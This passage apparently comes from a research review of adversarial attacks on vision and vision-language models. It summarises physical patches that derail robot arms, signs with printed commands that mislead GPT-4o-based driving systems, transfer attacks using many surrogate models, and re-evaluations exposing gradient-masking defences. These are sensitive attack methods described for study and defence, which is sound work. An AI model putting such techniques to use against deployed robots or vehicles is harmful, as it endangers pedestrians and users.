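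The clearest physical test is in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which used a real robot arm, an overhead camera and the open model OpenVLA-7B. The attacker knew details of the model's internal processing but saw only the beginning of a task when computing the patch. The researchers placed a printed patch, 18 by 18 centimetres, in the workspace facing the camera. The robot's success rate fell from 72% of 50 trials without the patch to 12% with it on one task, and from 58% to 8% on another.

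Chance cannot explain drops of this size, but the test did not include a printed patch with an ordinary pattern, and any unfamiliar object might disturb the robot. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, measured this effect in simulation by placing a random pattern and an optimised one under an object the robot had to handle. They computed the optimised patch on FastWAM and tested it unchanged on four other models. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with 400 trials per figure.

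| Model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.50 | 62.25 | 32.50 |
| LaWAM | 99.00 | 92.25 | 36.75 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50 | 86.00 | 38.75 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25 | 87.50 | 50.00 |
| π0 | 93.00 | 76.25 | 26.00 |

The random patch accounts for about half of the drop on FastWAM and for 11% to 25% of the drop on the other models. The optimised pattern accounts for the rest. If a plain patch had caused half of the drop in the physical robot test by Wang, Han and colleagues, the adversarial pattern would still have caused a drop of 25 to 30 percentage points.

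The patch's position also affects how well the attack works. When Liu and colleagues moved the optimised patch to the centre of the table, FastWAM completed 78% of tasks, more than with a random patch under the object. When they put the patch under the second object in two-object tasks, the robot almost always failed the whole task, but in 90% of the failures it had already handled the first object correctly. An attacker can thus choose which object the robot fails to handle by moving the patch, without computing a new one. Liu and colleagues also report that printed patches disrupted a real robot.

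*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) suggests that the patch's position hardly matters, because a real robot failed with it in each of three places. But with only three trials, the robot's normal failure rate could account for some of the failures. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, robots under the same attack method still succeeded 49% to 81% of the time on average, depending on the model. *When Robots Obey the Patch* also notes that path smoothing and mechanical redundancy can partly compensate for a robot's wrong decisions, much as memory does in a car.

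Switching an attack on and off gives better evidence that it caused a failure. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a real robot arm was putting a slice of bread into a basket. When researchers brought a printed patch into view, the arm moved to a position the attacker had chosen and stayed there. It resumed its task when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. In simulation, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of tasks without a patch, 39.5% with an ordinary patch and 79.3% with a physically simulated adversarial patch computed without the model's weights. Because the model also fails without an adversarial patch, an attack success rate that counts every failure includes many that the attack did not cause.

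Patterned objects, as well as flat patches, can make robots fail. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed a small textured ball near a real two-armed robot. The average success rate on five tasks fell from 43.2% to 17.6% with one model and from 60.2% to 28.4% with another. The paper does not give the number of physical trials or compare the textured ball with a plain one.

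Their results are also surprisingly regular. In all ten combinations of task and model, the drop on the real robot was between 79% and 84% of the drop in simulation. Even with 100 trials per condition, chance alone would typically move each percentage by more than ten points. The exact figures deserve little weight until someone repeats the test.

Simple image processing does not seem to help against patches. In simulation, the attack by Wang, Han and colleagues made robots fail 81.0% of tasks without a defence, 79.2% with JPEG compression and 80.2% with blurring. A very light blur greatly weakened one transfer attack on closed commercial models, but patches rely on large, strong patterns that survive blurring.

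### Signs with readable commands

Models that read text may also treat words in a scene as instructions. MotorBox's *Un cartello truccato può ingannare un’auto a guida autonoma. Ecco come*, an Italian press report, describes how researchers optimised the appearance of signs with words such as "proceed" and tested them on driving and drone systems based on GPT-4o and the open model InternVL. In one scene, the system issued a command to turn left although pedestrians were still on the crossing.

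The attack succeeded in 81.8% of driving tests, and the team also tested printed signs on a small robot vehicle. This weakness differs from the one in sign detectors because a person can also read the command but knows that pedestrians take priority over it. MotorBox notes that cars now on sale use other, often more specialised vision systems, so the result does not show that they are vulnerable.

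### Attacks outside research

The experiments above include no malicious attacks on vehicles or robots in everyday use. Gupta and Passerone cite a fatal Tesla crash in Florida and a collision between a self-driving Uber car and a pedestrian in Arizona as signs that vision systems lack robustness, but both were accidents in which nobody had altered the scene to deceive the car.

For a demonstration at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas, the security specialist Bill Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with printed stickers, according to Money.it's *Le auto invisibili sono possibili?*. Surveillance cameras still recorded the car, but the software connected to them did not detect it. Swearingen staged the test, partly to show how people could avoid automated tracking, so it shows that the method worked but is not evidence of a crime.

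Real attacks could also go unnoticed. If a sticker causes a car to miss a stop sign, investigators may blame dirt, glare or an ordinary software error, especially if someone has since removed the sticker. A lack of confirmed cases would therefore be only weak evidence that nobody has tried such an attack.

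## Studies of scale

The models that failed in the tests above range from small classifiers to the largest commercial systems, but few of those tests deliberately varied size. Developers can scale up a model by adding parameters and training images, doing more adversarial training, or letting it compute longer before it answers. Attackers can scale up by computing each perturbation on more surrogate models. Researchers have measured all four kinds of scaling, but a result about one is weak evidence about the others.

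### Larger models and more training images

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They tested six kinds of change to ImageNet photographs:

- random shifts in colour, contrast and brightness
- two families of semi-transparent geometric masks
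- objects cut out and placed on artificial backgrounds
- corruptions such as blur, noise and fog
- paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of the same objects

All these changes are visible, and none of them used a model's gradients. The attack success rate is the share of images that a model classified correctly before the change and wrongly after it. Zimmerli and colleagues averaged this rate over the six kinds of change and fitted two formulas, both in percent:

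$$\text{success}=55.53-3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{images}),\qquad \text{success}=141.18-13.39\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters}).$$

A tenfold increase in training images is associated with a success rate 3.2 points lower, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a rate 13.4 points lower. But larger models also tended to have more training data (the correlation was 0.59), so each formula partly includes the effect of the other kind of scaling. In a joint fit, the effect was 12.5 points for a tenfold increase in parameters and only 0.46 points for a tenfold increase in data.

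The joint fit may understate the value of data. Two CLIP models with the same ViT-L/14 design, one trained on 400 million images and the other on 2.5 billion, had attack success rates of 27.1% and 24.3%. This is a drop of about 3.5 percentage points per tenfold increase in data, close to the original estimate, though it comes from only one pair of models. The choice of images also matters. DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest rate, 10.3%. Two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images had slightly higher rates.

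The formula for parameters is unreliable outside the range it came from. At one billion parameters it gives 141.18 − 13.39 × 9 = 20.7%, about twice the rate of DINOv2-G, which has slightly more parameters. It reaches zero near 35 billion parameters and gives −6% at 100 billion, which is impossible.

An average over many changes can also hide a serious weakness, because an attacker who can choose the pattern would use the most effective one. The changes fooled one CLIP model on an average of 24.0% of the images, but a single pattern of circles fooled it on 87.7%.

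Training on similarly altered images can matter more than model size. Under another mask at its strongest setting, ResNet-50 classified 26.2% of images correctly in a ten-class test. After three passes through a training set in which half the images had a related mask, it reached 87.2%. DINOv2-B, with more than three times as many parameters, reached 86.5%, and six human participants stayed above 93%. The retraining did not protect ResNet-50 well against masks in unfamiliar colours.

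### The same models under gradient attacks

The same model families perform very differently under gradient-based attacks. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked the largest version of DINOv2, which did best in the comparison above, it scored only 7.4% at finding photographs of the same building. The smallest version scored 0.6%, so the model with about fifty times as many parameters did only about seven percentage points better.

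The calculation about aligned changes would predict this difference, since fog or a random colour shift is not aligned with a model's gradient. A model trained on varied images can learn to ignore such changes and still have a gradient large enough for an attacker to use.

Much larger models also fail under attacks computed for other models. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) used Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs altered with a budget of 16/255 to mislead Google's Bard. Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters classified 57.0% of the original photographs correctly but only 13.0% of the altered ones. For Llama 3.2 Vision with 90 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 63.5% to 27.0%. Both models are well above the size at which the formula of Zimmerli and colleagues reaches zero. Most of their parameters belong to the language model rather than the image encoder,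 so these results do not test the formula directly, but they show that a high parameter count does not by itself protect a model.

An earlier study seemed to find that progress made classifiers easier to attack. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, ran white-box attacks on 18 ImageNet models from 2012 to 2017. For each model, they searched for the smallest budget at which a repeated version of FGSM could produce a randomly chosen wrong class. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, they fitted

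$$\varepsilon_{\min}=0.062+0.029\,\ln(1-\text{accuracy}).$$

By this formula, AlexNet (56.9% accuracy) would need a change of about 9.6/255, while NASNet, the most accurate model at 82.7%, would need only 2.8/255.

The formula exaggerates the trade-off because Su and colleagues fitted it to six models on the Pareto frontier, where no other model was both more accurate and more robust. Along such a frontier, a more accurate model is by definition less robust, so only the steepness of the line is informative. Away from the frontier, a small MobileNet was about as accurate as AlexNet but was one of the most vulnerable models, so low accuracy did not bring robustness.

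This formula can't be extrapolated either, because it predicts that a model with 88% accuracy would fail without any change to the image, and later classifiers have exceeded that accuracy.

The two studies disagree less about model size than their headline results suggest. Su and colleagues found that architecture mattered more than size, but that deeper versions of the same architecture were slightly more robust to attacks that limit how much each pixel can change. Zimmerli and colleagues also found that larger versions within a family did better. But the gain under gradient attacks was small, and the strongest attacks in the 2018 study succeeded nearly 100% of the time on almost every model.

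### Scaling adversarial training

Ordinary training doesn't train a network to resist the worst input change within a size limit, so it is unsurprising that more of it improves robustness so little. Adversarial training has this objective, but with ten-step attacks, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10. They varied the size of the network, the loss, the number of attack steps and the length of training, and gave some networks a million synthetic images. They then took the best network at each level of computation, measured its robust accuracy with AutoAttack at the usual budget, and fitted

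$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\propto\;\text{computation}^{\,0.01}.$$

Increasing computation tenfold multiplies robust accuracy by $10^{0.01}\approx1.023$, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Going from 60% to 70% would take about five million times the computation. That estimate is very rough because it is very sensitive to the exponent, but any exponent near 0.01 makes this approach impractical.

The fit describes the training methods in the experiment, and improved methods can do better than it predicts. Networks trained with synthetic images gained more from extra computation than those trained without them. Debenedetti and colleagues also failed to reproduce a published result of 63.58%, reaching 59.92% with what they believed was the same method. Small details of training can therefore matter as much as a large increase in computation.

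Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, looked more closely at the role of data. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, using generators of different quality. For perfectly realistic images, their formula for the loss is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

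where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last term, $E$, remains however large both become, and it is higher when the synthetic images are less realistic. In one version of the fit, $E$ was 0.48 for perfect images and 0.56 for those from one of the best generators.

According to the formula, when the images are good, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate, so a hundredfold increase in computation should go into roughly ten times as many parameters and ten times as many images. By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of its size on more images, with the same total computation, and raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their best network reached 73.71% after training on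 500 million images, well above any result in the 2023 experiments.

Bartoldson and colleagues forecast that with further scaling, robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that getting there would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect images. The best network took a little over $10^{21}$. They estimate that 25,000 high-end graphics processors would need about 3,000 years to do the computation. The forecast is very uncertain because it extends the computation by a factor of hundreds of millions, and a better training method could change it, but it makes simply scaling up the 2024 method look hopeless.

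### Attacked images that also fool people

A limit below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong, or that some of the attacked images no longer show what their labels say. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the attacked images. The people averaged about 64% correct, and GPT-4 got 44%.

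If people classified all the remaining images correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, almost exactly where the formula levels off. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because too few of the four raters could recognise the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer. For example, one image labelled "horse" no longer looked like a horse to them.

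An adversarial example must, by definition, keep its meaning to a person, so these 727 images don't count. Without them, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. Invalid images therefore explain part of the network's errors, but the network still trails people by about 17 points.

The close match between the two 90% figures should be treated with some caution. The three people scored about 25 points higher on the unaltered versions of the same images but still made mistakes, as one might expect with 32-by-32-pixel photographs, so roughly a third of their errors on the altered images would probably have occurred without an attack. The altered images also came from attacks on one unusually robust network. Attacks on ordinary networks tend to look like noise, and people easily recognize the images despite them, so the result does not mean that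 human vision has a general limit of 90% at this budget.

### ImageNet and web-scale training

Scaling adversarial training has produced larger gains on ImageNet, where robust accuracy started from a lower level. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported a record robust accuracy of 38.61% under AutoAttack at 4/255, for a network adversarially trained for only ten epochs. Two years later, the AdvXL project trained a network with about a billion parameters on about five billion examples. According to Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, it reached 71% robust accuracy at the same perturbation budget, more than ten points above earlier work, and 83.9% accuracy on unaltered images.

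The methods and architectures also improved over those two years, so scale does not explain the whole increase from 38.61% to 71%. Still, AdvXL is good evidence that the tiny exponent from CIFAR-10 does not apply everywhere. One possible reason is that CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 real training images, whereas AdvXL scaled up its training dataset along with its network.

Robustness to perturbations of 4/255 may not carry over to larger ones. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), the accuracy of an adversarially trained transformer fell steadily as the perturbation budget grew, reaching about 0% at 16/255, the budget used in most transfer attacks on commercial models. AdvXL's 71% accuracy at 4/255 therefore does not show how accurate it would be at 16/255.

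Large-scale adversarial training also helps vision-language models. McDonald and colleagues compared three versions of LLaVA-1.5 on two captioning tests and two question-answering tests, with an attack budget of 4/255. The ordinary model's average score was 1.0. FARE-LLaVA, whose image encoder was briefly trained adversarially on ImageNet, scored 20.1. Delta2-LLaVA scored 61.5. Its developers trained the encoder adversarially from the start on images and text from the web, then continued adversarial training while teaching the whole model to follow instructions. They also used a training budget of 8/255, compared with 2/255 for FARE-LLaVA, so some of Delta2-LLaVA's lead comes from training against larger changes.

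The most recent attempt to measure how the computation needed for adversarial training grows is a study of text classifiers. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026) trained spam classifiers of different sizes until a strong attack succeeded at most 10% of the time. It counted all the computation for finding attacks and updating the weights, and required accuracy on ordinary text to stay within two points of its starting value. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples, but each round of training took more computation. When the classifiers were trained against a weak attack that inserts random tokens, no model of any size reached the target. The segmentation network trained on three-step attacks similarly failed under longer ones.

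### More computation at answer time

Developers can let a reasoning model write out more intermediate steps before it answers. In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this makes models harder to attack without adversarial training. For the text models o1-preview and o1-mini, more reasoning pushed the success rate of many attacks towards zero. One of these attacks inserted misleading text into an arithmetic problem.

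Images were a smaller part of the study. The researchers asked a version of o1 that accepts images to classify the altered photographs in Attack-Bard, the originals, and a set of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong. Accuracy generally rose with more reasoning on all three sets. But the attack success rate on the altered photographs levelled off far from zero. McDonald and colleagues put it at 46% at the start and 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown.

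The small drop in attack success, from 46% to 39%, may not be a gain in robustness. It is a difference of only 14 images out of 200. The study also counted every wrong answer on an altered image as a successful attack, including mistakes the model would have made on the original. More reasoning improved accuracy on the originals too, so some of the drop may reflect better classification. The altered images came from attacks on other models, and an attacker with access to o1's weights could probably have done better.

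McDonald and colleagues argue that reasoning helps only if the model can still interpret the altered image. In one of their examples, LLaVA described an altered photograph of a water bird as a person swimming. When they gave this description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked for a label, Claude answered "seashore" whether it reasoned a little or a lot. The description left out the bird, so more reasoning could not recover it. Delta2-LLaVA's description mentioned a black bird, and more reasoning then led Claude to the right species.

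The idea was tested by giving the three versions of LLaVA a choice of 30 labels for each photograph in Attack-Bard. The models answered either immediately or after describing the image and reasoning about it. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original, at once | Original, with reasoning | Altered, at once | Altered, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
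| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 |

On altered photographs, reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5 points for the ordinary model and by 9.5 and 11 points for the robust ones. McDonald and colleagues describe this as the rich getting richer. Relative to their starting accuracy, however, all three models gained 17% to 18%, so the robust models gained clearly more only in absolute points. In the same study, Qwen2.5-VL 72B gained 5 points and Llama 3.2 Vision 90B only half a point.

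InternVL3.5 with a 20-billion-parameter language model is built for long reasoning, but thousands of tokens of reasoning gave it little extra accuracy on Attack-Bard until researchers adversarially trained its image encoder. Reasoning then helped significantly. For one image of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the model with the robust encoder mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original model mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent and gave a wrong answer. The small gain before adversarial training fits what Yuan and colleagues found in commercial models, where the versions with reasoning were about as easy to attack as the versions without it.

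McDonald and colleagues also ran white-box attacks. They told each model to follow a short text if the image seemed to contradict it, and repeated that text up to five times as a crude way of adding computation. With a very large perturbation budget of 64/255, the repetition raised the average number of PGD steps before a successful attack from 25 to 63 for Delta2-LLaVA, but only from 6 to 7 for ordinary LLaVA. Even 63 steps take little time, so making an attack two or three times slower offers little protection against someone who can run it offline.

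In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning made open text models more robust when the attacker could see only the final answer. When the attacker could also see the intermediate steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

### More surrogates for the attacker

Attackers can use the growing number of public models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, computed targeted perturbations on 1 to 64 image classifiers at once, with a budget of 8/255, and tried them on seven other classifiers. If $T$ is the number of surrogates, the success rate followed

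$$\text{success}=\alpha\log T+C,$$

where $\alpha$ depends on the architecture of the target model and $C$ also on details such as the chosen wrong class. Each doubling adds the same amount. If one surrogate gave 10% and each doubling added 8 points, 64 surrogates would give 58%, and the next 8 points would take another 64. The line has to flatten eventually, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

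Averaging the surrogates' gradients tends to cancel directions specific to one model and keep those the models share. Liu and colleagues found that with a standard attack and many surrogates, so much cancelled that the combined gradient shrank almost to zero and the search stalled. The logarithmic growth appeared only with methods that look for changes common to the surrogates.

They also proved that the loss of the computed image approaches the best possible value at a rate of $1/T$ if the surrogates are drawn independently at random from all the models an attacker might face. Real surrogates don't meet this condition, since many have similar designs and the same training images, so the choice of surrogates matters as well as their number. Su and colleagues had found that perturbations from the two VGG networks transferred well to all the other models they tested, while those from most other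 networks worked mainly on networks of the same family.

Liu and colleagues used 12 versions of CLIP as surrogates to attack commercial vision-language models, trying to make each model mention a cat, car, ship, deer or bird. Even with this many surrogates, doubling the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 16/255 raised the success rate on GPT-4o, averaged over the five targets, from 47% to 86%. In later tests by Wang, Ma and colleagues, M-Attack succeeded more often with five surrogates than with three, which also suggests that extra surrogates help, although the added ones were of different kinds.

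A larger target model offered little protection. At 8/255, the attack with 12 surrogates succeeded 44% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-VL and 38% on the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision. At 16/255, the rates were 84% and 79%.

The attack requires a modest amount of computation. With 64 surrogates and 40 steps, each image takes at least 2,560 gradient calculations, which a single graphics card can do in minutes. Training a robust network takes far more computation, but the developer does it only once, while the attacker has to repeat the calculations for every image.

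Liu and colleagues report that extra surrogates also raised attack success against defences, by more than 30% against DiffPure and by more than 20% against two adversarially trained classifiers. But both classifiers were trained with early methods based on single-step attacks, which are much weaker than PGD. The result therefore does not show how much extra surrogates would help against a network such as AdvXL's.

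## Robust training and later re-evaluation

Adversarial training has produced the highest robust accuracy so far, but every measurement depends on the attacks used. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack. It also lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has measured for each network, so a network's rank can fall when a stronger attack appears.

### The records

The table shows some of the leading CIFAR-10 results of their time, at a budget of 8/255.

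| Year | Main addition | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Training on PGD examples | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network, extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | New network design, 50 million synthetic images | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Hundreds of millions of synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

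Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points from 2018 to 2020 and by about 8 in the next four years. In April 2026 the list had no entries from 2025 or 2026, which may reflect fewer submissions as well as slower progress.

The first row is good evidence that adversarial training works. Mądry and colleagues originally measured a robust accuracy of about 46% for their network, and years of stronger attacks have lowered this by only two percentage points. Other published defences did much worse, and the four at the bottom of the list have robust accuracies between 0.00% and 1.35%, hardly better than no defence.

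The undefended network on the list classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but it is an old design. The best undefended classifiers now exceed 99% on CIFAR-10, so the most robust network makes at least six times as many mistakes on unaltered images as they do. Combining networks can reduce this loss of accuracy. MixedNUTS, which mixes an accurate classifier with a robust one, has an accuracy of 95.19% without an attack and 69.71% under attack.

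At the usual ImageNet perturbation limit of 4/255, the leaderboard's record robust accuracy was 59.56% in mid-2024. AdvXL, the billion-parameter network from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), reached 71%. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 83.9%, compared with about 91% for the best undefended models. AdvXL's 71% isn't directly comparable to the similar CIFAR-10 record, because the ImageNet limit is half as large and the images are much bigger.

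All these figures are upper limits on robust accuracy. For one small network, RobustBench also gives a certified lower limit. The network keeps 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a proof guarantees 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. The trade-off is an accuracy of only 44.73% without an attack. The record holder has no such certificate, so its true robust accuracy could be well below 73.71%.

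### Additions that lost their gains

Some defences add a component to a network that is already robust. These are easy to check, because we can measure what the component contributed by comparing the defended network with the original. The table gives robust accuracy for three cases on RobustBench.

| Addition | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, strongest known attack |
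|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the 2024 record holder | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on the 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable neural differential equation | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all three cases AutoAttack shows an improvement, and a stronger attack leaves the network slightly worse off than it was without the addition.

MeanSparse replaces a value inside the network with its average when the two are close. For example, if the average is 2 and the operator ignores deviations below 0.3, then 2.2 and 2.25 both become 2. The slope is zero in this range, so a gradient attack can't detect that pushing the value past 2.3 would have an effect. The stronger attack used MeanSparse to compute the network's output but a smooth substitute to compute the gradient.

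This is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence's gradients no longer point towards nearby adversarial examples, although those examples still exist.

The neural differential equation no longer improved robustness when an attacker computed perturbations on the original classifier and applied them to the complete network. AROS, the out-of-distribution detector with the best results under attack, uses a similar stabilising layer, so it would be useful to test it with an attack computed on its feature extractor without that layer.

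### The multi-resolution ensemble

One instructive re-test concerns a defence that seemed to match adversarial training without using it. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, and about 78% and 51% with some adversarial training added. The best CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench has about 42.7%.

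The defence has three parts:

1. It makes copies of each image at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarges them to the same size and gives the stack to the network. It also adds noise and random shifts in position, contrast and colour.
2. It trains a small classifier on each of many layers inside the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that an attack which makes the final layer see a car often leaves the earlier layers seeing a dog.
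3. It combines the layers' answers with a rule called CrossMax, which is meant to stop a single fooled layer from deciding the result.

Suppose three layers score a picture of a cat. An attack has fooled the first, which gives 2 for "cat" and 10 for "dog". The second gives 5 and 3, and the third gives 4 and 1. Averaging the scores would give 3.7 for "cat" and 4.7 for "dog", which is the wrong answer. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score, which leaves −8 and 0 for the first layer, 0 and −2 for the second, and 0 and −3 for the third. It then subtracts the highest remaining value for each class, which is 0 for both. Finally, it takes the middle value for each class, which is 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so it correctly picks "cat".

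Fort and Lakshminarayanan had a reason besides AutoAttack to be confident in their model. Attacks on it produced changes that people could recognise as features of the target class, whereas attacks on ordinary networks look like noise. They proposed that a model for which attacks produce recognisable features will also be robust.

### How the first test misled

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code and without adversarial training. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, in line with the results the code's developers reported. Zhang et al. then built a stronger attack in stages, using the same perturbation budget of 8/255.

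| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed with averaging in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient also averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax during the search for a perturbation. The attacker computes the perturbation on a version of the defence that averages the layers' scores instead, but the perturbation still has to fool the complete defence.

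Averaging helps because it lets the attacker use the gradients of all layers at once. In the cat example without averaging, the −2 for "dog" depends only on the second layer, and the 0 for "cat" is a score minus itself, which stays at 0 when the pixels change slightly. The gradient therefore carries information about only one of the three layers. With many layers, a different layer can determine the score as soon as the attacker makes progress on the current one.

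The random noise and shifts hide the gradient differently, by making it vary from draw to draw. If the gradient for one pixel value averages 1 and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10, a single draw gives the right sign only 54% of the time, while the average of 100 draws gives it 84% of the time. As with transfer attacks, more correct signs mean a larger effect, which here rises from 0.08 to 0.68 of its maximum. Zhang and colleagues found that averaging more draws helped up to about 100, but not consistently after that.

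Two simple checks would have exposed the problem. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes, which became much smoother when they held the randomness fixed. They also planted adversarial examples in a modified copy of the defence, and the original attack found them in only 60% of cases.

The recognisable changes were also weak evidence of robustness. Many robust models have interpretable gradients, but this model had them and was not robust. The same was true of ME-Net, an older defence.

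Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test images. They repeated each test ten times, which accounts for randomness in the defence but not for the choice of images. With 11 correct answers out of 100, the true robust accuracy could be from about 6% to 19%, still far below 61.8%. They could not test the versions behind the claims of 78% and 51%, because those networks and their training code were not public.

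### An error in the re-test

The first version of this re-test, from November 2024, put the defence's robust accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the attack had exceeded its own limit of 8/255 on changes to the image. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds and applied the limit to each round's change from the previous result, instead of to the total change from the original image. The total was 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and it could reach 160/255, which is large enough to hide the picture in noise.

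Zhang and his colleague Florian Tramèr acknowledged the mistake within days. The figures in the table come from the corrected version. The new attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program tests them against the original defence and data.

Fort also ran a properly limited attack on a stronger version of the defence, which combined 54 layers. In preliminary results, this version kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. That is higher than the 13.6% found in the corrected re-test, but less than half of the 48% originally claimed and far below the accuracy of the best adversarially trained network. Both sides agree that AutoAttack had overstated the defence's robustness, but they disagree about how much remains.

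Fort also objects that some successful attacks change what a picture shows. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of classes, and most people chose "road" for a house and "mountain" for a sea, as the model had. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that some attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer match their labels, which partly supports the objection. But two selected images can't explain a fall from 47.9% to 13.6%, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own perturbations were recognisable.

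### Retraining a shared encoder

RobustBench evaluates classifiers, but general-purpose encoders are used for many other tasks too. Three methods retrain such encoders on attacked images, and they differ in what they train the encoder to preserve.

TeCoA (2022) uses text labels. It takes CLIP's image encoder $f_\theta$ and the text vectors $t_k$ for the names of the training classes, and solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f_\theta(x+\delta),t_y)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big(\cos(f_\theta(x+\delta),t_k)/\tau\big)} .$$

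This is ordinary adversarial training with text vectors in place of a classification layer. The model is trained to keep the vector for an attacked picture of a dog closer to the text vector for "dog" than to those for the other labels.

FARE (2024) needs no labels. It keeps a frozen copy $f_0$ of the original encoder and solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

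The loss trains the encoder to give an attacked image almost the same vector that the original encoder gave the clean image. Because $\delta=0$ is an allowed change, the loss also keeps the vectors of clean images close to their original values.

The difference matters when the encoder feeds a language model. Suppose one entry of the image vector separates dogs from cats, and another records the number of animals. TeCoA's loss depends only on the labels, so training may distort the second entry without penalty. FARE penalises a change in either entry. A language model that learned to use the original vectors should therefore work better with FARE's encoder, without retraining.

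FARE's loss also suggests why robustness can carry over to new tasks. Suppose $r$ is the largest distance that an allowed attack can move an image's vector, and a task computes its score as a weighted sum of the vector's entries with weights $w$. Then no allowed attack can change the score by more than $\|w\|_2\,r$. If $r=0.5$, the limit is 1 for any such task with $\|w\|_2=2$, so an attack cannot flip a decision with a margin of 1.5 but may flip one with a margin of 0.8. In practice this limit is not a certificate, because PGD may miss the largest distance, and the distance can be greater for images outside the training set.

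Double Visual Defense (2025), the method behind Delta2-LLaVA, trains both the encoder and the whole vision-language model on attacked images.

### Robust encoders in vision-language models

McDonald and colleagues also tested FARE-LLaVA under 4/255 attacks, twice the perturbation budget used to train its encoder. It averaged 20.1 on captioning and question answering, compared with 1.0 for the ordinary LLaVA-1.5, so its robustness partly extends to attacks stronger than those used in training.

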